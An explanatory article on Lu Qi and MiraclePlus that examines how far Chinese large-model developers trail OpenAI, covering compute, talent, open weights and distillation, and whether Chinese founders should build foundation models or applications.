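# Lu Qi on China's position against OpenAI and the United States in large AI models

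## Who Lu Qi is and why Lu sees large models as a turning point

Lu Qi (陆奇, born in Shanghai in 1961) is a Chinese American software executive who runs MiraclePlus (奇绩创坛), a startup accelerator in Beijing. An accelerator gives young companies a small investment and a short training programme in exchange for shares. Lu previously held senior posts at Microsoft and then at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and so has worked on both sides of the competition between American and Chinese AI.

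In January 2018, almost five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Lu said the United States still led China in advanced technology and talent, but the gap was shrinking fast. Lu credited China with structural advantages in population, data, industrial clusters and government policy. This is Lu's only documented judgment on the gap between the two countries. No transcript or press report of a talk by Lu on large models between 2023 and 2026 has been found, though some may well exist, so Lu's later views on the gap, on what China needs to catch up and on what Chinese founders should build are unconfirmed.

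Large model (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a very large neural network that a company trains on broad data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings, called parameters, learned from examples. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has more than 100 billion parameters. Chinese writers have no agreed definition of "large model" and often use it interchangeably with "foundation model". The second term is narrower and refers to a general-purpose large model on which developers can build many products, called applications.

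ChatGPT is OpenAI's own application. Other companies build theirs by sending requests to OpenAI's models through a programming interface, or API. In *AI时代的创业和投资机会在哪里?*, the business-school professor Zhang Yu (张宇) says that, for developers, the API was the most exciting part of the GPT-4 release in March 2023. Tsinghua AIR's *大模型及其发展趋势* likens large models to operating systems, such as Windows on personal computers or Android on phones. The comparison captures how a platform relates to the products built on it, but it works less well for costs, because a copy of Windows runs on the customer's own machine, while OpenAI has to pay for the computers that run ChatGPT.

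### From search engines to startups

Lu worked in search for most of two decades. At Yahoo, Lu rose to head engineering for search and advertising technology. Steve Ballmer then recruited Lu to Microsoft, where Lu helped launch Bing and later became an architect of Satya Nadella's strategy for AI and bots. Lu joined Baidu as group president and chief operating officer in January 2017 and stepped down in May 2018.

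That summer Sam Altman, then president of the American accelerator Y Combinator, recruited Lu to build a Chinese branch. Altman left the following year to run OpenAI, which Chinese laboratories would later try to catch. More than 1,700 startups applied for the 22 places in the branch's first class. Y Combinator closed the branch in November 2019, citing a change of leadership and a return to its Silicon Valley programme, and denied that friction between Washington and Beijing played any part. Lu kept the team and carried on as MiraclePlus, with separate funding. Lu said at the time that global conditions called for a fully local organisation, and that Y Combinator's requirement that startups spend the programme in the United States was impractical for most Chinese founders.

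MiraclePlus takes shares in every startup it admits, so any advice Lu gives founders on what to build also comes from an investor in their companies.

The US State Department sanctioned MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it on 19 October 2026 under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against the theft of trade secrets. The case concerns Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a startup founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, which the department sanctioned in the same action. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department accuses Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from theft, and alleges that Ding claimed Zhisuan could replicate Google's computing infrastructure. Its allegation against MiraclePlus is that the firm gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for an ownership stake. MiraclePlus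 denies having invested in Zhisuan and says it will seek to have the sanctions lifted. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later threw out the espionage counts and gave Ding a one-year prison term. The Justice Department is appealing the decision to drop those counts. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

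### What Lu said in 2018

Lu made the remark about the gap in Las Vegas, while opening Baidu's presentation at CES, the annual consumer electronics fair. 广胜 reported it for the Chinese portal NetEase. "AI is borderless," Lu told the audience, adding that technical innovation benefits people everywhere. Lu then listed Baidu's record: a deep learning institute in 2013, a Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014, the voice assistant platform DuerOS in 2015, and self-driving technology in 2016.

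Lu made the remark while promoting Baidu's launch of version 2.0 of Apollo, its open software for self-driving cars, which affects how much weight the remark deserves. The AI on show consisted of cars and voice assistants, and large models did not yet exist as a business. Lu also gave no measure of the gap, such as months or test scores, so "shrinking fast" is hard to check even in hindsight. He did offer a rough diagnosis, describing China as weak in the most advanced technology and in top people but strong in scale and state support.

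### Information, models and action

Some Chinese technology writers argue, starting from the cost of knowledge, that large models would change an industry more than the AI products of 2018 did. *The New Paradigm of Large Models*, Smart Era Software Development's undated digest of a longer text, sets out this argument. The digest treats GPT-4 as OpenAI's current model, which dates the longer text to about 2023. ShanghaiTech University's *通用智能相变后的宏观格局与机遇* (2026), a note on a forum held that June, develops a closely related idea. The argument may be Lu's, but neither work names Lu, and only a transcript would settle the question.

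The theory starts from the idea that any complex system has to take in information from its surroundings, represent it in a model good enough to reason and plan with, and act on its surroundings to serve its purpose. For example, a driver sees a figure at the kerb, recognises an elderly pedestrian who will cross slowly, and brakes.

In Lu's theory, an industry reaches a turning point when the cost of information, models or action changes from a marginal cost, which a producer pays for each additional use, to a fixed cost, which it pays once however many uses follow.

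The digest dates the turning point for information to 1995 and 1996. Travellers used to buy a new map for each new city. Google pays to assemble its map of the world and can then show it to one more person for almost nothing. As a result, people look up places they would never have paid to look up, and the advantage passes to companies that can raise the large upfront sum and spread it over the most users. Google Maps, the digest's example, appeared only in 2005, about ten years after distribution became cheap.

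The digest dates the turning point for knowledge to 2022 and 2023. Before then, knowledge came from people, so a hospital that wanted second opinions had to pay for a specialist's time for each patient. Earlier AI had a similar problem, because a company that wanted a translator and a spam filter had to train a separate system for each. OpenAI's models removed that expense in stages. In 2018, GPT-1, a single model with general training, beat specialised systems on many language tests. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a few examples in the request, with no further training. Additional training on following instructions then made the models reliable enough in conversation for ChatGPT. By that point, one expensive training run could serve lawyers, doctors and programmers.

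That leaves action, which in the digest includes robots and driverless cars. ShanghaiTech University's note also gives 1995 for information and November 2022 for knowledge, but it adds a turn for "cognition" on 24 November 2025. It links this turn to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and to Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software. According to the note, AI agents could from then on plan long tasks, use software tools and correct their own mistakes, and machines that act in the physical world will follow in about five years.

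The added turn fairly describes what happened to AI in 2025, but it also shows a weakness in the theory, which has no rule for deciding in advance what counts as a turn. If reasoning can be part of "models" in one version and a separate stage in another, the theory is better at organizing past events than at forecasting. The digest borrows a framework for its forecast from the economist Carlota Perez, who divides technological revolutions into eruption, frenzy, synergy and maturity. In that forecast, a bubble comes first, and then new firms that have built on the fixed cost of models dominate the market.

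### A worked example, and the cost of running a model

As an invented example, suppose an expert charges $50 to answer a question. A company spends $100 million to train a model that answers equally well, and each answer then costs one cent in computing. For *n* questions, the experts cost 50*n* dollars and the model costs 100,000,000 + 0.01*n* dollars, so the model becomes cheaper after about two million questions.

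| Questions answered | Cost with experts | Cost with the model | Model's cost per answer | Share of the model's cost that is running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 million | $100.01 million | $100.01 | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | $50 billion | $110 million | 11 cents | 9% |
| 100 billion | $5 trillion | $1.1 billion | 1.1 cents | 91% |

The middle row supports the theory best. An answer that cost $50 now costs 11 cents, and almost all of that is a share of money already spent on training. The bottom row is a problem for the theory. As use grows, the training cost per answer shrinks toward zero while the one cent of computing remains, so the cost of an answer from a very popular model is nearly all marginal again.

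Real services ran into this early. In *Peeling The Onion's Layers*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) estimated that the computing needed to run ChatGPT cost about $700,000 a day, or roughly $256 million a year. They calculated that using the same system for every Google search would add some $36 billion to Google's costs. Search is the clearest case of information at a fixed cost, and adding a large model would have brought back a substantial marginal cost. Tsinghua AIR says more bluntly that when models activate the whole network for each computation, a supplier can lose more money the more people use the product. Even the digest that announces the shift to fixed costs notes that OpenAI charges developers by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Lu's own firm, MiraclePlus, has a stake in the matter because it has invested in SiliconFlow, whose platform runs AI models and which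 would have little to sell if running them cost nothing.

A supplier also has to pay the fixed part more than once. LongPort reports that the AI infrastructure specialist Jia Yangqing told a group of visiting Chinese entrepreneurs that every new base model has to be trained from scratch. If a rival's better model makes the $100 million model obsolete within a year, the company must spend a similar sum again or lose its customers, so training becomes an annual expense. Google has to update its maps too, but it does not have to survey the world again each time a competitor improves.

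The best defense of the theory is that running costs have fallen by more than 98% over a few years, according to ShanghaiTech University's note. Yet the note also reports that companies including Uber and Amazon used up their AI budgets for the whole of 2026 within months. It explains this with the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. If the price of a unit of computing falls by 98%, a company's bill rises only if it uses more than fifty times as much. Low marginal costs have raised total spending because agents that work for hours use far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question.

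Large models can still be a turning point even though each answer costs something to produce. A hospital that can get an answer for 1.1 cents instead of $50 saves the same amount however much of the 1.1 cents is a fixed cost. But the analogy with the internet doesn't hold for suppliers. One more search cost Google almost nothing, so Google could give it away and earn the money back from advertising. A company selling access to a large model pays for every answer, and so does a startup that builds an application on someone else's model. The startup may lose money on its most enthusiastic users.

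## How far behind OpenAI China was, and what catching up would take

To sell answers by the token, a Chinese company needed a good enough model, and in the spring of 2023 Chinese developers had nothing that matched GPT-4. How far behind they were depends on the measure. The gap can be counted in months until a Chinese model does what an American one already does, in model generations, or in test scores. Being behind can also mean relying on methods developed elsewhere, because a country that copies quickly can look close in months and scores and still depend on others for every new idea.

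Lu said in 2018 that the gap was "shrinking fast," without using any of the countable measures. The weaknesses he named at the same time, in the most advanced technology and in top people, have more to do with where methods come from.

### Estimates after ChatGPT

Six months after ChatGPT appeared, Liu (2023) collected estimates from Chinese researchers and executives in *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say*. Qiu Xipeng, who led work on Fudan University's model Moss, thought Chinese models were already similar to ChatGPT in conversation but would need months to match it as tools for work. Yang Zhiming, founder of the Huawei-backed company iDeepWise, put the gap at one to two generations but was reluctant to express that in months or years, because OpenAI would keep speeding up.

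Generations are a poor measure of the gap, however, because OpenAI released its models at uneven intervals. GPT-3 came out in 2020, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2023, a laboratory that had matched GPT-3.5 was one generation and about six months behind, while one that had only matched GPT-3 was two generations and almost three years behind. Yang's answer could therefore mean anything from half a year to three years, so it doesn't contradict Qiu's "months".

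Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, raised a different problem that month in an interview with the *Global Times*. He believed that OpenAI had used only 100,000 questions to train GPT-3 into GPT-3.5, while many other companies had used several million and got worse results. Zhou gave no source for the number, but if it's roughly right, companies trying to catch up would have had to find out which data to use, because buying more would not have closed the gap.

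A year later, assessments of the gap conflicted. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese model company 01.AI, said in May 2024 that no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough to give the country its own ChatGPT moment, 17 months after the American one (Fortune, 2024). Lee was promoting a new chatbot of his own, which gave him a reason to criticize the existing ones. In the first half of 2024, HKU Business School tested 16 models in Chinese and English. Baidu's Ernie Bot 4 came first in Chinese, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. In English it came fifth, a little above GPT-3.5 Turbo and below GPT-4, which by these scores put it about a generation behind.

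### DeepSeek's technical catch-up

Chinese and American models' scores came much closer at the end of 2024. V3, from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 on widely used tests of language and reasoning. The World Economic Forum (2025) attributes V3's results to two design changes that each reduce the computing needed.

One change is the mixture of experts. A conventional network uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts splits much of the network into blocks, and a small routing network picks a few blocks for each token. The developer can build a very large model but run only part of it for each token, which eases the problem Tsinghua AIR described of suppliers losing money on models that activate everything at once. The other change is multi-head latent attention. While a model writes an answer, it stores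 long lists of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation these lists fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek's version stores a short compressed list and works from that.

In January 2025 DeepSeek followed with R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek said R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, according to a Reuters report carried by DW (2025). OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024, so the lag on those tests was about four months. Fortune (2026) ranks R1 lower, a few steps behind the GPT-4-class models of its day, and repeats the parent company's claim that training cost only $6 million. That figure covers the final training run of V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, and excludes earlier research and experiments.

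Test scores can also be a poor guide to how well a model works in ordinary use. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Beijing model company Zhipu, gave an example at AGI-Next, a meeting that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026 (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Zhipu had released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 with good results in reasoning and code. But when users asked it to program a playable version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt, the program it wrote was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected real programming environments and trained the model in them, rewarding it for code that worked.

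### Talent

Analysts usually name talent, compute and open research as the conditions for catching up. Lu's documented remarks bear only on talent.

The teams that caught up count against the 2018 diagnosis on talent. DW reports that DeepSeek resembles a research laboratory and consists mainly of young graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. *deepseek大模型生态报告* (2025), a report from the Chinese research institute 赛迪研究院, profiles seven members of the team, including the founder, Liang Wenfeng. It lists five under Peking University, one under Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and Liang under Zhejiang University. These seven are only a selection, but the list would probably be different if the company depended on returnees from America.

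Other teams are more mixed. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI and its Kimi models, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, as Lu did. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Lin Junyang, who spoke at AGI-Next as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was already working on large models at Alibaba in 2021 and has colleagues born after 2000. China can evidently train people who build models near the frontier and attract some back from abroad.

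Lu's diagnosis still holds on a narrower point about risk. Yao told the meeting that China has many strong researchers who will take up anything once someone has shown that it works. Pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from broad data, is very hard, but Yao expects Chinese teams to work out a proven technique within months. Few want to work on long-term memory or on models that keep learning after release, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. Liu Wei, who led Tencent's Hunyuan models, has made the same complaint and says China lacks "paradigm innovation", according to Digital Today.

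Yao suspects that much of this is a matter of time, since OpenAI began this work in 2022 and Chinese laboratories in 2023. I don't find the dates convincing.

Tang says Zhipu's founders dropped two successful lines of research to work on large models around the time they started the company in 2019, the year before GPT-3. Liang's explanation is about how companies are run. In a 2024 interview that DW quotes, Liang contrasted DeepSeek's loose management with the high costs and top-down control of the big technology companies, and doubted that those companies could keep innovating. If Liang is right, China needs to change how it runs its laboratories more than it needs to recruit abroad.

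DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, so the charge of pure imitation also goes too far. But mixture of experts, which DeepSeek also uses, is an old idea from outside China, and multi-head latent attention is a smaller invention than the reasoning models OpenAI introduced with o1.

### Compute

In May 2023, some Chinese executives did not think computing power was the obstacle. Zhang Zhen, founder of Beijing Whaty Technology Development, told Liu that developers could rent "garbage time", the idle night hours of global cloud providers. Huang Yan, an investor, was more concerned, and pointed out that no Chinese developer had invested as much as OpenAI. Zhang's plan suits jobs that can stop in the morning, but training a leading model uses thousands of linked chips for weeks. The United States had also restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

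By January 2026, the people training the models were describing a serious shortage of computing power. Speakers at AGI-Next named limited computing capacity and export controls as key hurdles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Lin thought American computing capacity might be ten to a hundred times China's. Lin also said that OpenAI and its rivals put a huge amount of computing power into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba's team uses most of its capacity to serve existing customers.

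That second difference makes the first one worse. In an invented example, an American laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese one has 10 units and needs 9 for its customers. The American laboratory has 10 times as much compute in total, but 50 times as much for research.

Lin's ratio can be converted into a lag in years using a growth rate. Li Guangmi, the moderator at AGI-Next, said that compute at each leading model company grows about tenfold a year. If one side has *R* times as much compute as the other, and both grow by a factor *g* each year, the side with less reaches the other's present level after log *R* / log *g* years. With *g* = 10, a tenfold difference is a lag of one year and a hundredfold difference is a lag of two.

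Each improvement in methods shortens the wait only a little. Yang Zhilin said Moonshot had doubled what its models learn from each token of training data by using Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). If doubling that efficiency halves the compute needed, and compute grows tenfold a year, it saves log 2 / log 10 = 0.3 of a year, or a little under four months. R1 followed o1 by about four months, much less than the one to two years that the compute ratio alone would suggest. Part of the difference must come from efficiency, and part comes from a follower being able to skip the experiments that failed.

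Lee told Bloomberg in March 2025 that the scarcity of chips had pushed DeepSeek forward. Lin made a similar argument at AGI-Next, saying that rich laboratories waste chips on models that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and computing systems together. DeepSeek's two design changes fit that account. But American laboratories can adopt the same changes once DeepSeek publishes them, and apply them to far more chips.

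The lasting remedy would be Chinese chips, but developing them is slow. Yao sees China as strong in electricity and infrastructure but weak in chip production, especially lithography (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), and in the software that goes with the chips. Lin recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked whether models would still use the Transformer, the standard network design, in three years, because a new chip took that long to bring out. Lin had no answer. The Transformer was still standard three years later, and Lin now regrets not having pushed for a joint design.

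Cai Cuihong of Fudan University expects American pressure to backfire. In an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai argues that Chinese developers now organise their work around catching up with closed American models, and that further pressure would end this and produce a different kind of contest. That may happen in the long run, but so far the developers themselves describe the shortage as a handicap.

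### Open weights and open research

In a late 2025 *Financial Times* column, Lee presents openness as China's way of competing with richer rivals. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot and Meituan all let users download leading models, while American development has become more closed. Lee compares the contest to the one between Android and Apple's iOS, and says the Chinese companies solve problems together.

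Published weights let anyone run and adapt a model, but they don't reveal the training data, the failed attempts or the reasons for each choice, so a laboratory can release weights and keep its research private. Lin said Qwen's public code is "basically just some scripts" beside a large number of models. The models have still helped other researchers. Alibaba's team released one with 1.8 billion parameters, which it had built for internal tests, because master's and doctoral students could not afford to experiment on a larger one.

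DeepSeek went further with R1, publishing its method for training reasoning as well as the weights. Lee called this "stunning" in remarks reported by DIGITIMES. Moonshot later built on published research. Its Kimi K2 model uses multi-head latent attention, which came from DeepSeek, and a version of Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan published in 2024. At least some Chinese laboratories therefore practise open research and draw on American work that is still public.

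It is doubtful that Chinese laboratories would keep releasing open models after catching up. In a discussion published by ChinaTalk, Li Hang of ByteDance endorsed a rule from the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum that the best company will not open its models, the second-best will not if it wants to challenge the leader, and the third or fourth may do so to gain an advantage. On this view, a Chinese laboratory that took the lead would have reason to close its models. Baidu's open Apollo software, which Lu was promoting in 2018, fits the rule because Baidu trailed Google in self-driving cars.

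### Distillation

American officials offer a less flattering explanation for the catch-up. They point to distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the other company's training while paying only for the queries. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

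Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, that an unnamed US official called it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

The technical record suggests that distillation was one factor among several. It cannot explain a more efficient network design, and it cannot easily explain all of R1, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and showed users only a summary. In DeepSeek's published method, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the successful attempts, so the signal comes from the checker rather than an American model. Still, copied answers could have improved Chinese models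 at many other stages. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the American outputs. Only the developers could do that, and they have little reason to publish the result.

### The gap in 2026

In late 2025 Lee wrote that DeepSeek's two newest models reasoned as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about four months old. Within weeks Tang told AGI-Next that the gap "might still be widening". Tang argued that Chinese developers compare their open models with the American models they can see, while most American work is closed. Tang had just led Zhipu to a stock-market listing in Hong Kong, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Tang therefore had strong commercial reasons to sound more optimistic, which makes the admission more credible than Lee's praise.

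In a later interview with Lee on NetEase, the interviewer put the commonly accepted gap at 6 to 12 months, and Lee did not dispute it. Lee said that most breakthroughs still come from the United States and that Chinese teams master them quickly, because the first moon landing is the hardest. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models remain some months behind the strongest public American ones. The leading American laboratories also have better unreleased models, so the public comparison understates the gap.

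A lag of some months is shorter than most readings of "one to two generations" in 2023, but it does not show that China is about to overtake. At AGI-Next, Li Guangmi asked how likely the world's leading AI company was to be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20% and called that "already very optimistic". (The Decoder reported "less than 20 percent", but the transcript says 20%.) Yao thought the probability was "quite high", citing how quickly China had copied and then improved on foreign products in manufacturing and electric vehicles. Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was also hopeful but gave no figure. He pointed to WeChat as a Chinese application that became world-leading using a technology that began in America.

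Yao and Lin may disagree less than they seem to. Yao's optimism came with conditions: progress in lithography, a stronger market for business software, and more people willing to take risks. Suppose, for illustration, that China needs all three and each independently has a 60% chance. The chance of getting all three is then about 22%, close to Lin's answer. But Yao did not say that all three were necessary, and someone who thinks low-cost engineering can make up for missing chips would estimate a higher chance.

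## Whether Chinese founders should build foundation models or applications

A founder in Beijing can build a good business without beating OpenAI, but has to choose between training a model and building on someone else's. Lu's position on this choice is unconfirmed, as is whether it has changed since 2023.

The nearest thing on record to advice from Lu on this choice dates from 2020, when he asked startups to explain "Why now?" in their pitches. Most MiraclePlus startups then worked in fields such as chips, life sciences and satellites, but the question also applies to the choice founders faced in 2023. A founder building a tool for lawyers could answer that programs had become able to read contracts, while a founder training a general model could answer only that ChatGPT had shown it was possible, as could dozens of other teams. Chinese developers had released 79 models with more than a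 billion parameters by 28 May 2023 (林, 2023, *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*).

### The price of a model

The usual case for applications starts with cost. Zhang Xin, co-founder of a computing company, told 林 that training a model like GPT-3 took a month on a cluster of about a thousand chips and cost more than $12 million. That sum covers a single run, and GPT-3 was already three years old by then. The founder Li Bojie wrote on 01.me (2023) that a foundation model company needed an initial investment of hundreds of millions of dollars and that there was no first-mover advantage left. Li Bojie advised any team not full of stars to start in a niche, earn revenue quickly and expand from there.

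Even DeepSeek, which is known for its thrift, spends a lot. Kai-Fu Lee guessed in a March 2025 interview with Bloomberg that its operating costs were about 2% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024, which would be about $140 million a year.

Model developers had few customers from whom to recover such sums. SenseTime, one of China's best-known AI companies, had only a little over ten customers for its large models in mid-2023, 林 reported. One listed company complained that when it connected a large internet company's model to its own systems, the model immediately crashed. Some manufacturers planned to work with AI companies just long enough to learn their methods, then hire their own teams.

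Fortune (2023) reported that in November Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called China's many foundation models a waste of resources and urged developers to build applications instead. Baidu had its own model and stood to gain if other companies built on it rather than competing with it. Still, his complaint had merit, because China had 79 models and few paying customers.

### What MiraclePlus can afford

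MiraclePlus pays every startup it admits $300,000 for 7% of the shares, which values the company at $300,000 / 0.07, or about $4.3 million. That is roughly a third of the cost of one GPT-3 training run. The table expresses larger sums as multiples of the $300,000 investment, taking $200 million as the low end of Li Bojie's "hundreds of millions".

| Item | Amount | Number of $300,000 investments |
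|---|---|---|
| One training run for a model like GPT-3, 2023 | $12 million | 40 |
| MiraclePlus's first fund, October 2019 | $55 million | 183 |
| DeepSeek's operating costs for a year, by Lee's guess | $140 million | 467 |
| Starting a foundation model company | $200 million | 667 |

Running an accelerator doesn't necessarily give Lu a financial reason to steer founders towards applications. Later investors pay for the startups' training runs, and the accelerator keeps its shares. Lee's own model company, 01.AI, reached a valuation of more than $1 billion within eight months of its founding in March 2023, according to Fortune (2024). A 7% stake in a company worth $1 billion is worth $70 million, or 233 times what MiraclePlus pays.

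New funding rounds would shrink that stake, and a model company needs more of them. Suppose new investors buy a fifth of the company in each round. MiraclePlus would then keep 7% × 0.8² = 4.5% of an application company that needs two rounds, and 2.3% of a model company that needs five. For MiraclePlus to make a hundred times its money, the application company would have to reach a value of about $670 million and the model company about $1.3 billion. A successful model company could easily be worth twice as much as a successful application company, so dilution gives Lu no strong reason to discourage model builders.

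The accelerator's terms have more effect on who applies. Lee, who had run Google in China before founding 01.AI, had no need to sell 7% of the company for $300,000. The few founders who could raise enough to train a leading model mostly don't need an accelerator. If Lu tells the others to build applications, that is probably good advice for them, whatever his own interest, but it is weak evidence about whether China needs another foundation model.

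MiraclePlus's confirmed investments, SiliconFlow and AgiBot, suggest a narrower interest. SiliconFlow benefits when more applications use the models it runs, regardless of who trained them. AgiBot makes robots. But these two companies are a small part of a portfolio that grows twice a year, so they can't show how Lu divides the money between models and applications.

### General models against specialised ones

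Cheap applications are a poor refuge if the next general model can do the same job. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, pressed this objection on ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, at a Beijing panel in March 2024, translated by Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*

Li Hang thought China still had many opportunities in applications, because Chinese companies had done so well with the mobile internet. Zhang replied that past success was no guide, since developers were now aiming for generality and some companies went bankrupt whenever OpenAI released a new version or feature. Li Hang answered that if GPT-4 and a small model both score 90 points on a task, the small one may be the better business because it costs less. Zhang countered that ChatGPT had killed "all kinds of translation software".

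That was an exaggeration, since Google Translate and DeepL carried on. But falling prices have strengthened Zhang's argument. In 2023 Li Bojie estimated that GPT-4 cost about $10 to read one research paper. Suppose a specialised model does it for a tenth of the price and costs $100,000 to develop. It saves $9 a paper and pays for itself after about 11,000 papers. If both prices fall by 98%, in line with the fall in running costs since 2023, the saving drops to 18 cents and the developer needs about 556,000 papers to break even. A specialised model can still be profitable at very high volumes, but small startups rarely have them.

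A specialised application, by contrast, can run on a general model and switch when a better one appears. Its protection has to come from something the model lacks. Li Bojie thought a company's own data and working procedures could provide that. Xinmin (2025) reported that Han Xinyi of Ant, which was building health products, argued similarly at a discussion in September 2025 that a medical service which combines knowledge of the patient with help in carrying out treatment offers something a general model cannot replace. The investor Zhu Xiaohu was sure that AI would replace low-code and no-code software, and expected the market for editing and collaboration tools to shrink greatly.

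Zhu and Han may both be right, because they were talking about different products. An editing tool works mainly on text that the user can paste straight into a chatbot. A medical service needs records, doctors and the patient's trust, and Han saw AI as the doctor's assistant for now. Zhang's warning applies most to a startup whose only advantage is a skill that the next general model will also have.

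### A market without OpenAI

Chinese founders are partly protected from that threat. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in China, and Beijing reportedly shut down the workarounds that local developers had built (Fortune, 2023). Chinese rules also keep out foreign models that regulators have not vetted, which leaves about a billion internet users to companies such as Baidu, according to the South China Morning Post. A new OpenAI feature therefore takes few customers from a Chinese startup when it is released. The threat arrives when a Chinese model can do the same thing, so with a gap of 6 to 12 months between Chinese models and OpenAI's, the founder has roughly 6 to 12 months to prepare.

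The closed market also created a need for Chinese models, which was the best argument for training one in 2023. Li Bojie said that summer that commercial APIs cost too much and open-weight models were not good enough. But Li expected the open models to catch up with GPT-3.5 within a year, and the strongest closed models to be left to wealthy customers and frontier research.

Open models improved roughly as Li Bojie had hoped. By the end of 2024, a founder could download and adapt DeepSeek's V3, which was far better than GPT-3.5. China still needed someone to train such models, but a handful of developers could supply everyone else. Regardless of what Lu advised in 2023, founders had much less reason to train a foundation model by 2025.

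### Kai-Fu Lee's change of course

The reasons changed quickly at Lee's company, 01.AI. In March 2024, a year after founding it, Lee complained that too many model companies were run by researchers who cared "only about making a great model." "That science fair phase needs to end," Lee told Fortune. Lee still wanted to build models, but wanted to put more effort into selling them.

A year later 01.AI launched Wanzhi (万智), a platform that helps companies use DeepSeek's models. Lee told Bloomberg that chief executives had come back from the 2025 Spring Festival wanting DeepSeek in their companies, but the model wasn't connected to their customer records, finance systems or staff databases. One executive asked employees what they used it for, and they said fortune-telling. Lee compared DeepSeek to the kernel of Windows, which is of little use to an ordinary person without the rest of the operating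 system, and 01.AI would supply the other parts that companies needed.

Lee argued that foundation models were becoming interchangeable, and that a company that charges for one has trouble competing with an open model that is free to download. In most markets the leader makes a lot of money, the runner-up breaks even and the others fail. Lee expected three Chinese developers to survive: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Lee included ByteDance because it could spread the cost of training over more customers than anyone else. Lee added that investors in China and the United States had largely stopped backing new foundation model companies and were putting their money into applications and infrastructure.

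Lee has stayed on this course. 01.AI now sells industry models and AI agents to companies, according to a Financial Times interview that Lee republished. 企业家杂志's *放弃热门通用大模型，李开复 65 岁二次创业，道出 AI 行业真相* (2026), whose title describes Lee as giving up general models and starting again at 65, repeats a joke that AI has turned the gentle "Teacher Kai-Fu" into a top salesman. ITBear's headline for a July 2026 interview with Lee was that it makes little difference which of China's top ten large models one uses.

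A company selling the layer above the models would like customers to believe this. It may well be true for answering questions about a company's holiday policy, but it is less convincing for agents that write software for hours, because small differences in reliability at each step compound. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, their chances of completing 50 steps without a mistake are about 61% and 36%.

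Building applications is not obviously safer either. Zhang told the March 2024 panel that he had envied the foreign market for business software ever since returning to China some 25 years earlier. He thought many Chinese companies still relied on manpower where American ones bought tools. Li Bojie had warned that Chinese customers were reluctant to pay for software that merely connects a model to an application, and advised selling it together with a model, which is close to what Wanzhi does. Larger companies can sell the same package. At the end of July 2026, ITBear reported that ByteDance was merging the teams behind Feishu, its office software, and Doubao, its chatbot, to speed up its sales of AI to businesses. ByteDance already has the office software, so it can offer customers both a model and an application.

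### How the companies have fared

More model companies have survived than the three Lee forecast, though Lee had allowed for a fourth or fifth. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot was still training leading models. Xue (2026), a vice president of the model company MiniMax, presented its plans to reach users worldwide at that year's Shanghai Forum. A July 2026 headline about a top ten also suggests that the field had not narrowed to so few.

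Moonshot is the strongest counterexample to the view that new entrants had no chance. It started in 2023, the same year as 01.AI, and still trains its own models, while 01.AI builds on other companies' models. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, was an established researcher in language models, so Moonshot fits Li Bojie's exception for teams of stars. Its example doesn't make training a model a reasonable plan for a typical startup with $300,000.

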